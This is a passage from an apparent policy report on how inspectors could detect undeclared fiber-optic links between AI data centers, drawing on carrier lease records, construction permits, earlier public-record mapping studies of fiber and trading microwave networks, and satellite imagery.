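Contracts can also become public when a city owns the fiber, because many city contracts are public records, or when the parties end up in court. For example, WorldCom's bankruptcy led to a published ruling in 2006 on whether a customer's rights under an IRU survived. But carrier bankruptcies are not a reliable way to find undeclared links.

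### How much carriers' records could prove

The strongest argument for using carriers' records is that carriers need them to be right. If a digger cuts a cable with 432 strands, the repair crew has to reconnect each one correctly, and the carrier has to know which customers have lost service. Under IRUs, owners commonly promise to have repair crews available at any hour. An owner that falsified its splice records to hide a customer would make its own repairs harder, and would also have to make its invoices and test results match the false records.

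These records would also cover much of what AI companies do now. In 2024, one cloud company bought 864 strands on a single long-distance route, enough for three of the 240-strand links described earlier. According to Compute Law Blog, this was the largest such deal of the year. The blog also reports that the largest cloud companies accounted for 57% of dark fiber installed in US metropolitan areas from 2020 to 2024. Some related statistics on the blog cover only sales by one fiber owner, Zayo, so this share may not hold for the whole market. Even so, very large cloud companies still use other companies' fiber.

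But the cable's owner may not know who the final user is. IRUs often let the customer resell the capacity, so the owner's records may name a smaller carrier that has passed the strands on to an AI company. A route can also cross cables with several owners, each of which sees only its own segment. Records were incomplete even in the FCC's mandatory collection, which let carriers enter "unknown" if they could not reasonably identify who supplied their IRU fiber. An inspector might therefore have to follow a chain of contracts through several companies, and one missing record could keep the inspector from identifying the final user.

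Confidentiality is an obstacle, but a government could remove it by law. Several companies told the FCC that US freedom of information law protected their filings as trade secrets. The FCC answered that the law allows it to withhold such information from the public but does not require it to. Inspectors would need only a legal right to see the records, which would not have to be published. A new rule requiring carriers to declare certain leases could provide that right.

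Access to carriers' records would not help if an operator owned the whole cable, because only the operator and its contractors would have the splice records and test results. Leasing is often quicker and cheaper than building today, but an agreement that checked leases and ignored private cables would give evaders a reason to build. Inspectors would then have to look for the construction.

Carriers' records would also not show extra wavelengths on a declared link. Even the invoices would stay the same, because IRU prices depend mainly on the number of strands and the distance.

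## Do permits and right-of-way records reveal new fiber?

A company that lays its own cable can stay out of carriers' lease records, but it still has to cross other people's land. In the United States, a 300 km route may need permission from dozens of agencies and landowners, and most of the public agencies keep files that outsiders can see. These files are good evidence that somebody is building a cable along a particular route, but they contain much less about who will use it or how much it can carry.

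### Approvals for a 300 km route

Suppose a company wants a new cable between two declared sites 300 km (186 miles) apart in the American West. About 65 km of the route crosses federal land, and most of the rest follows state highways. The route also crosses a railroad and runs along city streets at both ends, where some of the cable hangs on utility poles.

| Approval | Who holds the record | What it shows | When it usually appears | Can an outsider get it? |
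|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal right of way and environmental review | The agency that manages the land | Applicant, exact route, conduits, stated purpose | Months or years before digging | Usually |
| State highway permit | State transportation department | Applicant, drawings, dates | Weeks or months before | Usually, on request |
| Railroad agreement | The railroad | Applicant, crossing point, depth | Months before | Rarely |
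| City street permit | The city | Applicant, contractor, streets, dates | Days to months before | Usually |
| Pole attachment | The pole's owner | Applicant, poles, type of cable | Months before | Rarely |
| Utility-marking request | The state's 811 center | Contractor, exact place, start date | A few days before | Rarely |

The best records are for federal land. Under the Federal Land Policy and Management Act, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) can grant rights of way across the 245 million acres it manages, mostly in western states. The MOBILE NOW Act of 2018 gives federal agencies 270 days to decide on a complete application for a communications line. But the National Environmental Policy Act often requires an environmental review first, which can take longer.

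The Bureau of Land Management's *Zayo Prineville–Reno Fiber-Optic Project* (2022) is one such review, for a line the fiber company Zayo planned from Oregon to Nevada. It lists the land-survey sections the line would cross on bureau land, most about a mile square. The conduits would lie about 3 feet deep and 5 to 8 feet from the edge of the road, with an access vault every 2,500 to 3,500 feet and a sign about every 500 feet. At those spacings, a 300 km route would have roughly 280 to 390 vaults and nearly 2,000 signs.

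The review covers only 93 of the line's 433 miles. The Forest Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service chose to review their land separately, and the BLM did not know when Zayo would build on land outside the BLM's control. An inspector would have to piece together the whole route from several agencies' files.

Federal rules require each state to have a policy for utilities along federally funded highways. The state's transportation department issues the permits, often through district offices. An inspector could request these permits under the state's public records law, although some states withhold details of critical infrastructure.

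Running fiber across a railroad normally requires a private contract, so the railroad knows exactly where the cable crosses but has no general duty to publish the location. Records for city streets are more open. Section 253 of the Communications Act leaves cities in charge of managing their streets, and many cities post digging permits online.

Section 224 of the same act gives telecommunications carriers and cable television companies the right to use investor-owned utilities' poles. If existing wires have to move to make room for a new cable, the pole's owner notifies the wires' owners, so a competitor may learn about the cable long before the public does. A company that carries only its own traffic does not have this right and would have to negotiate for space.

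The last record before digging is a request to have buried utilities marked. State laws generally require anyone planning to dig to submit this request to a center, usually by calling 811, two or three working days ahead. The center passes it to utilities with pipes or cables nearby, which mark the ground with paint or flags. Each request covers a limited area and expires after a few weeks. At one request per mile, the 300 km route would produce at least 186 requests.

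These requests would be especially useful to an inspector because they generally cover private land as well as public roads. They also show that a contractor expects to dig within days, whereas a company may obtain a permit and never use it. But the centers rarely publish the requests, so inspectors would need a legal right to search them.

### How much warning an inspector would get

The public record of dates for Zayo's 649-mile route from Dallas to El Paso is unusually good because a federal grant pays for part of the route. According to Zayo's *Middle Mile Grant Program Bi-Annual Performance Report* (2026), work on rights of way and permits began in April 2024. Construction began a year later, when Zayo had finished only about 10% of its right-of-way work. By March 2026, it had finished 99% of the permit work, 67% of the right-of-way work and 29% of construction.

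An inspector who followed the permits would therefore have had about a year's warning of the whole project, but possibly much less of a particular stretch. The private and local approvals also caused delays. A contract with the Fort Worth and Western Railroad stalled for months, and Zayo was still waiting for a water district's permission to cross a levee.

Even Zayo's grant report is unclear about how much cable is in the ground. It lists more than 700,000 feet (133 miles) as installed by the end of March 2026, but its progress table shows only 62 miles of new fiber. One figure may count empty conduit and the other finished cable. Zayo had to file the report only because it received the grant.

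Vero Fiber Networks' plan for a 450-mile line from Reno to Las Vegas became public even earlier. The Mineral County Independent-News' *New fiber optic line that will run through county proposed* (2022) described the route and burial depth in July 2022. The BLM was still taking comments on the project in January 2024, according to its notice *BLM opens public scoping for the Reno to Las Vegas Fiber Optic Project* (2023), so readers of the local paper had at least 18 months' notice.

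### What permits miss

The most important detail these records omit is the end user's name. In its review, the BLM gives better rural broadband as the goal of the Prineville–Reno line, and it names no customer in its description of the project. But when Zayo announced a longer route that includes this line, it told investors that a "webscale customer" had anchored the route. In other words, a very large internet company had committed to using the fiber, which helps justify the cost of building it. After completing the route, Zayo (2025) described it as "purpose-built for AI and cloud workloads."

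Both accounts can be true, since rural internet providers can buy capacity on the same cable. But an inspector who had only the BLM's review would have had little reason to connect the line with AI.

Carriers can keep a customer's name private for some time. In April 2026, Zayo announced a large construction program with an unnamed "global AI infrastructure partner." Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new ‘monster' customer* later identified the partner as Nvidia. At the time of that report, Lumen still declined to name its partner for a route it is building from Seattle to Minneapolis. A company that wanted an undeclared link could use the same arrangement. The carrier would apply for every permit in its own name, and the applications could all be accurate without revealing the customer.

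Permits also tend to omit the number of fiber strands. The BLM's review describes three to six conduits, each 1.25 inches across, but gives no strand count. Land agencies have little reason to ask for one, because a cable with 24 strands and one with 864 can fit in the same trench.

Laying cable on private land creates fewer records. A landowner who lets a company run a cable across a farm may sign an easement, and the company will often record it at the county office to protect itself if the farm is sold. If the company owns the land, it needs no easement. It would be hard to build the whole 300 km on private land, because the cable would have to cross public roads, and each crossing normally needs a permit.

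Pulling a new cable through existing conduit may not require a digging permit. The permits for the original conduit might be years old and name a company that has since sold it.

### A cable filed under another company's name

The BLM's review of Zayo's line lists applications from three other companies to lay fiber along the same highway in La Pine, Oregon. One applicant, Middle Mile Infrastructure, LLC, is a subsidiary of Meta. The entry does not mention Meta, so a search of the review for "Meta" or "Facebook" would miss the application.

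Middle Mile Infrastructure has also built a route close in length to the 300 km example. Fierce Network's *Facebook lays fiber across the entire state of Indiana* reported that the company laid 77 miles of cable from the Ohio border to Indianapolis to help connect Facebook's data centers in Iowa and Nebraska with those farther east. Another 85 miles would continue to the Illinois border, according to Government Technology's *Facebook is building a 150 mile fiber backbone across Indiana*. The two parts total about 260 km.

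Facebook publicly named its subsidiary in *Building backbone network infrastructure* and explained that the subsidiary would sell spare capacity to other providers, acting as a telecommunications carrier where necessary. The carrier role created more public records. The South Dakota Public Utilities Commission's *Order Granting Certificate of Authority* describes the subsidiary's plan to build a fiber network and sell point-to-point data transmission. The Tennessee Public Utility Commission named Meta as the parent company when it considered whether the subsidiary had enough money to provide service.

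The case is good evidence that searching permits for AI companies' names is not enough, but that state utility records can reveal an owner. An evader would have more reason to avoid those records, and could do so by creating a company that sells no service to the public or by paying an established carrier to build the route. Inspectors would then need a legal right to ask each applicant who owns it and who will use the cable.

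### Europe, the United Kingdom and China

The EU's Gigabit Infrastructure Act covers planned construction as well as existing ducts. Network operators must submit the location and type of planned works, the parts of the network involved, the expected start date and duration, and a contact at least two months before they first apply for a permit. This gives better early warning than most American states offer, because the information goes through a national contact point. Like the EU's register of ducts, though, the rule may not cover a company building a cable only for itself. Operators also don't have to disclose the customer or the number of strands.

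The United Kingdom's National Underground Asset Register is a digital map of buried pipes and cables in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its main purpose is to prevent accidental damage during digging, so access is mostly limited to asset owners and people who plan or do that work. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides the legal basis for requiring owners to supply data about equipment in streets. Even a complete register of streets could miss a cable across private fields, and it would show existing cables, not planned ones.

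An inspector looking for planned work in England would find Street Manager more useful. Companies use this government service to request permission to dig up streets. Major works normally require three months' notice, and the service publishes much of its data, including the location, dates and organization responsible. But that organization may be a carrier working for an unnamed customer.

In China, companies need official permission to dig up city roads or run cables across highways. Some local governments publish these approvals, but coverage varies. The state-owned carriers' public tenders may be more informative. A tender for a particular route can give the endpoints, length, winning contractor and number of strands, which is more than most American permits disclose about capacity. Large national cable tenders often give only total quantities, which would not help locate a single route.

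Chinese law lets projects that involve national security or state secrets skip public tenders, so the lack of a tender would be very weak evidence that no link existed.

### One route among thousands of miles

The volume of lawful construction makes any single route harder to pick out. In 2026, Zayo announced that it was building 8,000 route miles for its new program, containing more than 15 million fiber miles, or an average of nearly 1,900 strands along each route. In total, the company had more than 15,000 route miles underway, so an undeclared 186-mile route would equal about 1.2% of one company's construction.

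Lumen plans to expand its US intercity network from 16.6 million fiber miles at the end of 2025 to 47 million by the end of 2028, according to Compute Law Blog's *Long haul and middle mile fiber for AI data centers*. The plan involves 34 million new fiber miles, although the two totals differ by only about 30 million. These figures, like Microsoft's 120,000 fiber miles, don't measure how much digging is involved, so route miles better indicate how many permits an inspector would have to check.

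New fiber near an AI site is also normal. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Fiber Broadband Association Middle Mile WG* (2026) gives an industry estimate that each new large data center needs about 135 route miles of new fiber to reach three main network connection points. At that rate, connecting 100 new sites covered by an agreement would take roughly 13,500 miles of lawful construction. The Fiber Broadband Association, which commissioned a related forecast, represents the industry and has an interest in high numbers, but even half that mileage would be a lot to check.

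Lawful routes also tend to run between the same places an evader would want to connect. Zayo's executives told Fierce Network that they chose routes based on where power was available and where they expected data centers to be built. Zayo is building a new route between Reno and Las Vegas in addition to the one Vero planned, so an inspector looking for a link between sites near those cities would find at least two candidates with ordinary commercial explanations. The Bureau of Land Management has also approved a 404-mile line across northern Nevada (*BLM approves Middle Mile fiber optic network in northern Nevada*).

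The search is easier if inspectors start at the declared sites. Researchers have used public records to map networks, and inspectors could use permits to list every new cable that runs near both ends of a possible link. There may be only a few, and inspectors could then ask each builder to name its customers and provide its splice records.

The short spurs into the sites may be easier to identify than the long route between them. A permit to bring fiber across the road beside a declared data center is tied much more closely to that site than a permit for a cable along an interstate, and the operator could be required to explain each such permit. The inspector would still have to look for cables that cross only the operator's own land or enter through conduit already under the road.

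## Have outsiders mapped hidden networks before?

Outsiders have used public records to reconstruct communications networks whose owners preferred not to publish the details. One group of researchers mapped the long-distance fiber that 20 carriers used in the United States, and another mapped radio networks that trading firms had licensed, sometimes under unfamiliar names. Neither group could order companies to answer questions, so their results give a rough idea of what inspectors could learn before using any legal powers.

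### A fiber map built from public documents

*InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015) mapped long-haul fiber in the continental United States. It included any connection that was at least 30 miles long, joined cities of at least 100,000 people, or had at least two providers. The 40-mile cable between sites A and B in the earlier example would have qualified.

The researchers began with maps from nine carriers, including AT&T, Comcast and Zayo, that already showed exact routes. These maps contained 512 conduits between cities. The researchers then checked the routes against public documents such as right-of-way filings, environmental reviews, press releases and indefeasible right of use (IRU) agreements. The documents often named other companies in the same trench. For example, plans for a highway near Orlando showed Comcast's cable alongside the lines of a phone company, an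 electric utility and a gas company.

The third step added 11 carriers whose maps showed which cities they connected but not the routes between them. The researchers provisionally drew each connection along the nearest known road or railway. Finally, they went back to the public documents to confirm or correct these guesses. There are usually only a few possible rights of way between two cities, so they could sometimes confirm a route by ruling out the others.

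Sprint's connection from Los Angeles to San Francisco is an example of the last two steps. Sprint's map showed both cities but gave little detail about the route. The researchers searched the web for the two city names plus "fiber iru at&t sprint" and found a document that put Sprint and AT&T on the same route as the companies that later became parts of CenturyLink, Level 3 and Verizon.

The document was a United States Tax Court opinion, *Anschutz Co. v. Comm'r* (2006). One question was whether Qwest, the company that built the route, had used a reasonable method to allocate its construction costs, so the court had to describe what Qwest built and for whom. The opinion came out more than 17 years after Qwest started work in December 1988, so an inspector looking for a link built last year would need a faster source.

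The opinion is also a reason to be careful with this kind of evidence. Each carrier bought conduit along only part of the route, so a carrier's name in the document does not prove that it had fiber all the way from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Qwest also laid spare conduits for itself along the whole route, without a particular buyer in mind. In 1995 it finished joining some of the empty segments with 153 miles of new conduit, giving it a working system from Los Angeles to Roseville, near Sacramento. Anyone who bought spare conduit like this could add a cable with far less digging than a new route would need.

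The researchers occasionally even found leases, which are usually confidential. A map from Cox, a cable company, showed its connection between Gainesville and Ocala, Florida, only as two named points. The researchers found a public lease agreement showing that Cox used Level 3's fiber there, and they already had Level 3's route.

### Trenches were easier to find than tenants

The finished map had 273 cities, 2,411 links and 542 conduits. Each link is one carrier's connection between two cities, so the conduits averaged more than four carriers each. About 90% of the conduits had at least two of the 20 carriers, 63% had at least three, and 53% had at least four. Nineteen carriers shared the conduit between Salt Lake City and Denver.

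The 11 carriers added in the third step contributed 1,153 links but only 30 new conduits, because almost all of their links ran through trenches the researchers already knew about. A map of trenches therefore seems to become nearly complete quickly, which helps anyone listing the possible routes between two data centers. It is less useful for finding an undeclared link, which may share a trench already on the map with other carriers' cables.

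The list of tenants was much less complete. Durairajan and colleagues compared their map with 4.9 million traceroutes, tests that list the routers a message passes through as it crosses the internet. Router names often indicate the router's owner and location. Between Portland and Seattle, the public documents had revealed 18 carriers, and the traceroutes suggested another 13. A private link between two AI sites would carry no public internet traffic, so this method would not find it.

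Durairajan and colleagues went through hundreds of documents but write that their map "is not complete." They covered 20 carriers, at a time when the internet consisted of more than 40,000 separately run networks. None of the 20 was a large cloud company such as Google or Microsoft. They mostly left out fiber within cities, which would include many of the short spurs into data centers. The map also predates the recent construction for AI.

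### Checking the map

In *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure*, Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues (2018) wanted to use the map to work out how fast the American internet could be. They often measured longer delays than the mapped distances implied, so they compared the map with better data from several networks.

The most detailed comparison used a file of exact routes that Zayo publishes on its website. For the typical link, the shortest path in Zayo's file was 8% longer than the distance in InterTubes, but some differences were much larger. Between Atlanta and Nashville, InterTubes had 405 km and Zayo's route was 619 km. Between Reno and Salt Lake City, InterTubes had one route of 814 km, whereas Zayo's file contained three, of 841, 921 and 1,019 km. The content delivery company Akamai also shared its routes. Of the links that Akamai and InterTubes both listed with the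 same carrier, half were within 10% of the length in InterTubes, but a few were up to 300 km longer.

For 31 links, or about 6%, the path was unknown and InterTubes had only the straight-line distance. These were mostly long east-west links, so they made up at least a third of the total distance.

The check also revealed tenants missing from the map. AT&T publishes round-trip times for messages between major cities on its network. For seven pairs of cities, the published time was shorter than light would need for the round trip along AT&T's shortest route on the map. That route was 928 km between Chicago and Indianapolis, which implies a round trip of at least 9.1 milliseconds, but AT&T reported 5. The map also contained a 323 km conduit between the two cities, with no record that AT&T used it. AT&T was very probably in that conduit or another of similar length.

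An inspector could try the same test on two declared sites. If data travels between them faster than the declared routes allow, there must be a shorter route. A slower result would not rule one out, because the operator could send the inspector's test over the declared route.

Some errors may have been deliberate. A fiber provider told Bozkurt and colleagues that published maps contain routes copied from Google Maps driving directions, to hide the real ones from competitors. They knew of no case where this changed the length much. They also learned that providers sometimes add spools of extra fiber to slow a link down, so that they can charge more for a faster one. The fiber length measured in an acceptance test is therefore only an upper limit on the distance to the other end.

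The comparison covered only networks that published or shared their data, and it mostly tested the lengths of known routes. It did not measure what share of American fiber is missing from InterTubes, and there appears to be no complete list to check InterTubes against.

### Trading networks between Chicago and New Jersey

High-frequency trading firms make money by reacting to a price change a few microseconds before their competitors. Many important prices change first at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's data center in Aurora, Illinois, and the firms then trade at data centers in New Jersey, almost 1,200 km away. They send their most urgent messages by microwave along chains of radio towers, because signals travel about 50% faster through air than through glass fiber and the towers can follow a straighter path than a cable.

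In the United States, a company needs a license from the FCC for each of these links. The license file is public and gives the coordinates of the transmitting tower and of the towers that receive its signal, along with the frequencies and dates. Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2020), in *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks*, used these files to reconstruct the networks in four steps:

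1. They searched for every license within 10 km of the exchange's data center in Aurora.
2. They kept only fixed microwave links in the category for industrial and business users, which left 57 candidate companies.
3. They dropped companies with fewer than 11 filings. With 10 or fewer towers, some hops to New Jersey would have to be more than 100 km long, which is too far to work well. This left 29 companies.
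4. They joined each company's links wherever two of them shared a tower, and looked for an unbroken path to the other end.

Nine companies had a connected network to the Equinix data center in Secaucus, New Jersey, on April 1, 2020. The fastest was New Line Networks, with an estimated one-way time of 3.96171 milliseconds. Pierce Broadband was second, less than half a microsecond behind. One of the nine used 22 towers and another used 74.

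The license dates also let the researchers see how the networks changed. New Line Networks received 55 licenses in 2015 and had a complete path by the start of 2016. A competitor, National Tower Company, canceled 71 licenses in 2017 and 2018 and disappeared from the map. A similar record for fiber would help an inspector see when a connection became possible and when the owner gave it up.

Some companies filed under unfamiliar names. Bhattacherjee and colleagues found almost nothing online about Jefferson Microwave, Pierce Broadband or Webline Holdings, although details in the licenses and press reports suggested ties to well-known network providers. They could not always confirm these ties, so they used the names on the licenses. They still found the routes because they began their search with a place instead of a company. A search by location would also have found the Oregon application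 from Meta's subsidiary, Middle Mile Infrastructure.

False names could still mislead researchers if one network split its licenses among several companies. Bhattacherjee and colleagues acknowledge that it would look like separate networks, perhaps none of which would reach New Jersey. They suggest matching the email addresses in the filings or looking for incomplete networks that fit together. They could not see links on unlicensed frequencies, though they think such links are unlikely on this crowded route. They also could not measure the delay that the radio equipment adds or see the connections inside the data centers.

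The gap in the data most relevant to verifying fiber links is at the two ends of the route. The last tower is usually some distance from the data center, and a short fiber connection covers the rest. The researchers had the coordinates of radio towers in several states but no records of the fiber that connected those towers to the exchanges. They assumed that this fiber existed wherever a tower stood within 50 km of the data center, and that it ran in a straight line.

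In an earlier study, *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2014) reconstructed at least 15 licensed microwave networks from FCC records and other data. They also found some independent evidence that the networks were in use. Between April 2010 and August 2012, the delay between price changes in Chicago and the trading response in New Jersey fell by about 3 milliseconds. They attribute the first part of the fall to a new, straighter fiber route and a later part to the microwave networks. An inspector could not confirm the use of a link between AI data centers this way, because training a model across two sites produces no public record with timestamps.

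### Towers in Europe and antennas near Chicago

Alexandre Laumonier, an anthropologist, traced similar networks in Europe, where he had no single database as convenient as the FCC's. In *HFT in my backyard*, he complains that Belgium's radio regulators are not very transparent. He worked from scattered official files, conversations with people in the industry, and visits to towers with binoculars and a camera. By comparing two documents, he deduced that Jump Trading, a Chicago firm, had added a third dish to a tower at Hannut between February 2012 and February 2013.

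Jump had also bought a former US Army tower near the French border. The Belgian government auctioned it in December 2012 with a starting price of €255,000, and bidding reached €5 million. According to someone who attended, the auctioneer did not know who the buyers really were or why they wanted the tower. The sale was on record, but understanding it required knowledge of the trading business. Other projects in the region were easier to notice. In 2016, two trading networks proposed masts about 300 meters tall in Kent, England, as reported in ISPreview's *1000ft Masts for Financial Trades Could Boost Broadband in Kent* (2016).

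Bob Van Valzah found another kind of network by accident. In March 2018, when he was between jobs at Chicago trading firms, he cycled through an industrial park and saw a tower with four large antennas. As an amateur radio operator, he recognized them as shortwave antennas, whose signals can cross an ocean. He then searched the FCC's records using methods Laumonier had developed (Van Valzah, 2018, *Shortwave Trading*). Laumonier, who published the article on his blog, added that he had found at least five trading firms behind the shell companies involved in such projects.

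Van Valzah searched for experimental shortwave licenses within 100 miles of the Chicago exchange's data center and got nine results. Two were bogus, four had no shortwave antennas, and one was the tower he already knew about. The other two were real sites, in Wanatah, Indiana, and Elburn, Illinois. He needed aerial images and visits to distinguish these three sites from the other six results. Companies had applied for licenses in 2015, so some of the evidence had been available for more than two years.

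Van Valzah's test for a real site, described in The SWLing Post's *Shortwave Trading Part IV (Final Post)* (2018), requires an antenna pointing toward a distant market and a connection to a local one. At Wanatah, the local connection was hard to confirm. The tower owner's microwave links covered about two-thirds of the distance to the exchange, and Van Valzah concluded that a local internet provider's network carried the data the rest of the way. At Elburn, he saw a microwave dish but had not yet found it in the FCC's database. He needed to visit the sites even though every radio link is supposed to have a license.

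### What carries over to fiber

Knowing the endpoints would help an inspector as much as it helped these researchers. They listed 57 companies from the licenses around one building in Illinois, and knowing the second endpoint helped them cut the list to nine. An agreement would give inspectors the location of every declared site. Ten sites make 45 possible pairs, and permits near each site could help inspectors decide which pairs to check first.

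A long route also gives an inspector many chances to notice it. If a trading firm had hidden one of its licenses, the others would still have shown a line of towers with a gap, and the towers on each side would have shown where to look. Permits for a 300 km cable could reveal a missing section in the same way. A 40-mile link would offer fewer chances, and leasing existing strands might require no new filings along the route.

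The main difference is that fiber needs no spectrum license. Governments license radio because two transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other. A license protects its holder, so trading firms have a good reason to file accurate coordinates even when they would rather keep the route secret. Light in a fiber stays inside the glass and doesn't interfere with other links, so neither governments nor operators have a similar reason to register the fiber.

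| | Licensed microwave in the US | Fiber in the US |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Each radio link | Construction, depending on the land |
| Where the records are | One federal database | Many agencies, cities and landowners |
| Location | Coordinates of every tower | Often one stretch of the route at a time |
| Changes after construction | New and canceled licenses | Usually no public record |
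| Clues to capacity | Frequencies | Sometimes the number of strands |
| What is visible from outside | Dishes and the direction they point | Very little once the cable is buried |

Radio licenses are less informative in some other countries. In the United Kingdom, one type of license lets the holder set up any number of links within a range of frequencies, according to *AP Wireless and MBNL equipment* by Ofcom, the British telecom regulator. A researcher could not trace a chain of towers from a license like that. Ofcom also said in reply to a Freedom of Information request (2024) that it had no list of licenses for high-frequency trading, though its public portal shows licensees' names and technical details.

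Neither InterTubes nor the map of trading networks shows how much capacity is in use. InterTubes records which carriers share a conduit, but not how many strands each carrier has or what equipment is attached to them. The radio licenses are a little better, because the frequencies allow a rough estimate of a link's capacity. That estimate would be within a fairly narrow range, whereas one fiber pair could carry anything from nothing to more than 50 Tbit/s.

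The carriers and trading firms that hid these networks only wanted to keep information from competitors, and they still filed the paperwork that the law required. An operator breaking an international agreement would have much more to lose and could plan from the start to avoid leaving public records. I would therefore treat both maps as evidence that public records can produce good leads, but not as an estimate of how often those records would expose a deliberate violation.

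### Why an evader could not simply use microwave

Trading firms can use microwave links because they send very little data. Laughlin and colleagues estimate that the price changes they studied amounted to about 20,000 bits in a trading day. AI training needs far more capacity and gains almost nothing from saving a few milliseconds, since each update takes several seconds.

A microwave link between two towers can carry about 1 Gbit/s, according to *cISP* (2018), a proposal for a faster internet that would combine microwave with fiber. At that speed, sending one full gradient for a 2-trillion-parameter model would take about nine hours, compared with 0.6 seconds over a single well-equipped fiber pair. Radios may have improved since 2018, but even one 20 times faster would need almost half an hour. Shortwave is far too slow, at a few kilobits per second according to Van Valzah. At 5 kbit/s,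 the same gradient would take about 200 years.

Adding more radio links quickly becomes impractical. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) assumes that doubling the capacity of a route requires a second chain of towers beside the first, with no more than 70 km between towers. A 300 km route needs at least six towers, so matching one 800 Gbit/s wavelength would take 800 chains and about 4,800 towers. The paper's proposed network would connect 300 pairs of cities across the United States with only 2,526 towers.

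Methods that exchange data less often make microwave slightly more plausible. Google's 12-billion-parameter model trained over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which a few parallel microwave links could provide. For the 2-trillion-parameter model, each exchange would still take more than two hours at 1 Gbit/s, even with each number rounded to 4 bits. An operator training a small model this way would need either a public license for each link or unlicensed frequencies, and either way there would be dishes on a tower near each site.

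## Can satellites and aircraft see fiber being laid?

A photograph shows almost nothing of a cable once it is underground, but laying it takes machines and often leaves a strip of bare soil that commercial satellites can photograph. How much is visible depends on the installation method, and an operator who wants to avoid attention can choose one that leaves few traces.

### What each method leaves on the ground

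Open trenching is the easiest installation method to spot. The CPUC, California's utility regulator, describes a trench 12 inches wide with at least 42 inches of soil above the cable. An excavator piles the soil beside the trench, and the crew lays the conduit and refills the trench. CPUC's *Estimated Construction Emissions Associated with Typical Fiber Optic Cable Installation Projects* assumes a construction corridor 40 feet (12 m) wide, although the machines may disturb only about 15 feet of it.

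In open country, crews often plow the cable in. A tracked vehicle pulls a blade through the soil, opening a slot about 4 inches wide and feeding in the cable as it moves. In firm soil, the plow leaves a track in the vegetation like a road vehicle's but wider. Wet ground may need regrading and reseeding, but the CPUC describes a lighter plow on oversize rubber tires that does much less damage.

In cities, crews can cut a slot an inch or two wide in the pavement, lay conduit in it and fill it with a cement-like mix. The Fiber Broadband Association (2023) says a typical crew has about ten people and averages around 1,500 feet a day.

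Horizontal boring leaves most of the surface undisturbed. A rig drills from one small pit to another, and the crew pulls conduit back through the hole. NETL (2018), the US Energy Department's fossil energy laboratory, warned that a boring machine can travel more than 30 m underground with no equipment above its path.

Stringing cable on existing poles disturbs no soil. Electric utilities can also run fiber inside the ground wire on their transmission towers. In *The Logical Place for Long-Haul Fiber Is Underground*, the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell describes this as utilities' usual approach in the past, but it now recommends burying the fiber, which would make the work easier to see.

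| Method | Width of disturbed ground | What is visible | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trench | 0.3 m trench in a strip 5 to 12 m wide | Machines, piled soil, bare strip | Hours or days for the trench, months for the strip |
| Plow | 0.1 m slot in a track a few meters wide | Plow, flattened vegetation | Weeks to a growing season |
| Narrow street cut | 2 to 5 cm | Crew, thin line on the road | A day for the crew, years for the line |
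| Boring | Small pits with undisturbed ground between them | Drilling rig, pits | Days to weeks |
| Poles and power lines | Little or none | Trucks, then a thin cable | Hours at each pole |

The durations are rough estimates. Grass can cover a strip within weeks in a wet spring, while a scar in the Nevada desert may last for years.

Installing fiber in existing pipes leaves even less for satellites and aircraft to photograph. According to CPUC's *Project Description*, former affiliates of the pipeline company Williams began installing fiber in idle pipelines in the 1980s.

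### What satellites and aircraft can resolve

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and the images are free. Each pixel is 10 m across, so the whole 12 m construction corridor would be about one pixel wide. Commercial images are much sharper. Korda (2026) writes in *Eyes in the Sky* that several companies offer pixels of 25 cm or better, enough to see people, and that larger satellite fleets can photograph the entire globe every day at 50 cm. The second claim is probably too generous, because daily images of all land have usually had pixels of about 3 m, with 50 cm images only of places that customers order.

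Radar satellites work at night and through clouds. In coherent change detection, analysts compare two radar images taken from nearly the same orbit. Undisturbed ground returns almost the same echo both times, while digging or heavy traffic changes it. Korda gives an example in which radar showed disturbance on roads into a facility that looked ordinary in a photograph. Rain, farming and growing crops also change the echo, so the method should work better in a desert than in a farming state like Iowa.

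Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites, whose images are free, pass over the same place every six days on average, according to Pipeline Technology Journal (2021). Their pixels are too coarse to show a trench, but a strip of disturbed ground might change the radar echo from the pixels it crosses. An inspector could then order sharper images of that area.

Aircraft can fly below the clouds and take pictures with pixels of a few centimeters, fine enough to show the trench. Pipeline companies have long used helicopters to look for people digging near their pipes. *Operational performance validation results for a satellite-based ROW monitoring solution* lists the drawbacks as bad weather, long gaps between flights and observers' subjective reports. Trees also obstruct the view. Ball Aerospace flew radar over pipeline routes in 2016 and 2017 to test whether it could detect equipment under vegetation,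 according to *Synthetic aperture radar for pipeline right-of-way monitoring* (2018). The greater obstacle for an international agreement is that inspectors' planes, unlike satellites, need permission to fly over a country.

### A 40-mile trench

Suppose the operator of sites A and B digs an open trench along the whole 64 km between them. The trench is narrower than one pixel in an image with 50 cm pixels. It might appear as a faint line where the soil contrasts with the grass, but an analyst would do better to look at what is beside it.

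Digging a trench 0.3 m wide and 1.1 m deep produces about 0.33 cubic meters of soil per meter of length. Loose soil takes up perhaps a quarter more space, enough for a ridge about 1.5 m wide and 0.5 m high. In an image with 0.5 m pixels, the ridge would be three pixels wide and cast a shadow, and an excavator 3 m wide and 9 m long would cover about 100 pixels. In a Sentinel-2 image with 10 m pixels, both would be narrower than one pixel and would blend into the color of the surrounding ground.

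The CPUC's planning figure is one mile a day, or 0.6 days per kilometer, so one crew would need 40 working days. Actual construction can be much slower. Even the faster of Zayo's two figures for its Dallas–El Paso route, 133 miles in about a year, comes to 1.7 days per kilometer.

An inspector who photographs the area at 50 cm resolution every five days will get eight images during the 40 days of work. If clouds spoil each image with a probability of one half, independently of the others, the chance that all eight fail is 1 in 256, so the inspector would almost certainly get a picture of the crew somewhere along the route. The real chance of failure is higher because clouds often persist for weeks, but a slower crew would allow more attempts.

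Watching only one point on the route would work much less well. If the trench there is open for a single day, the chance of getting a clear image of it is 1 in 10. After that day, the inspector would have to recognize the refilled strip.

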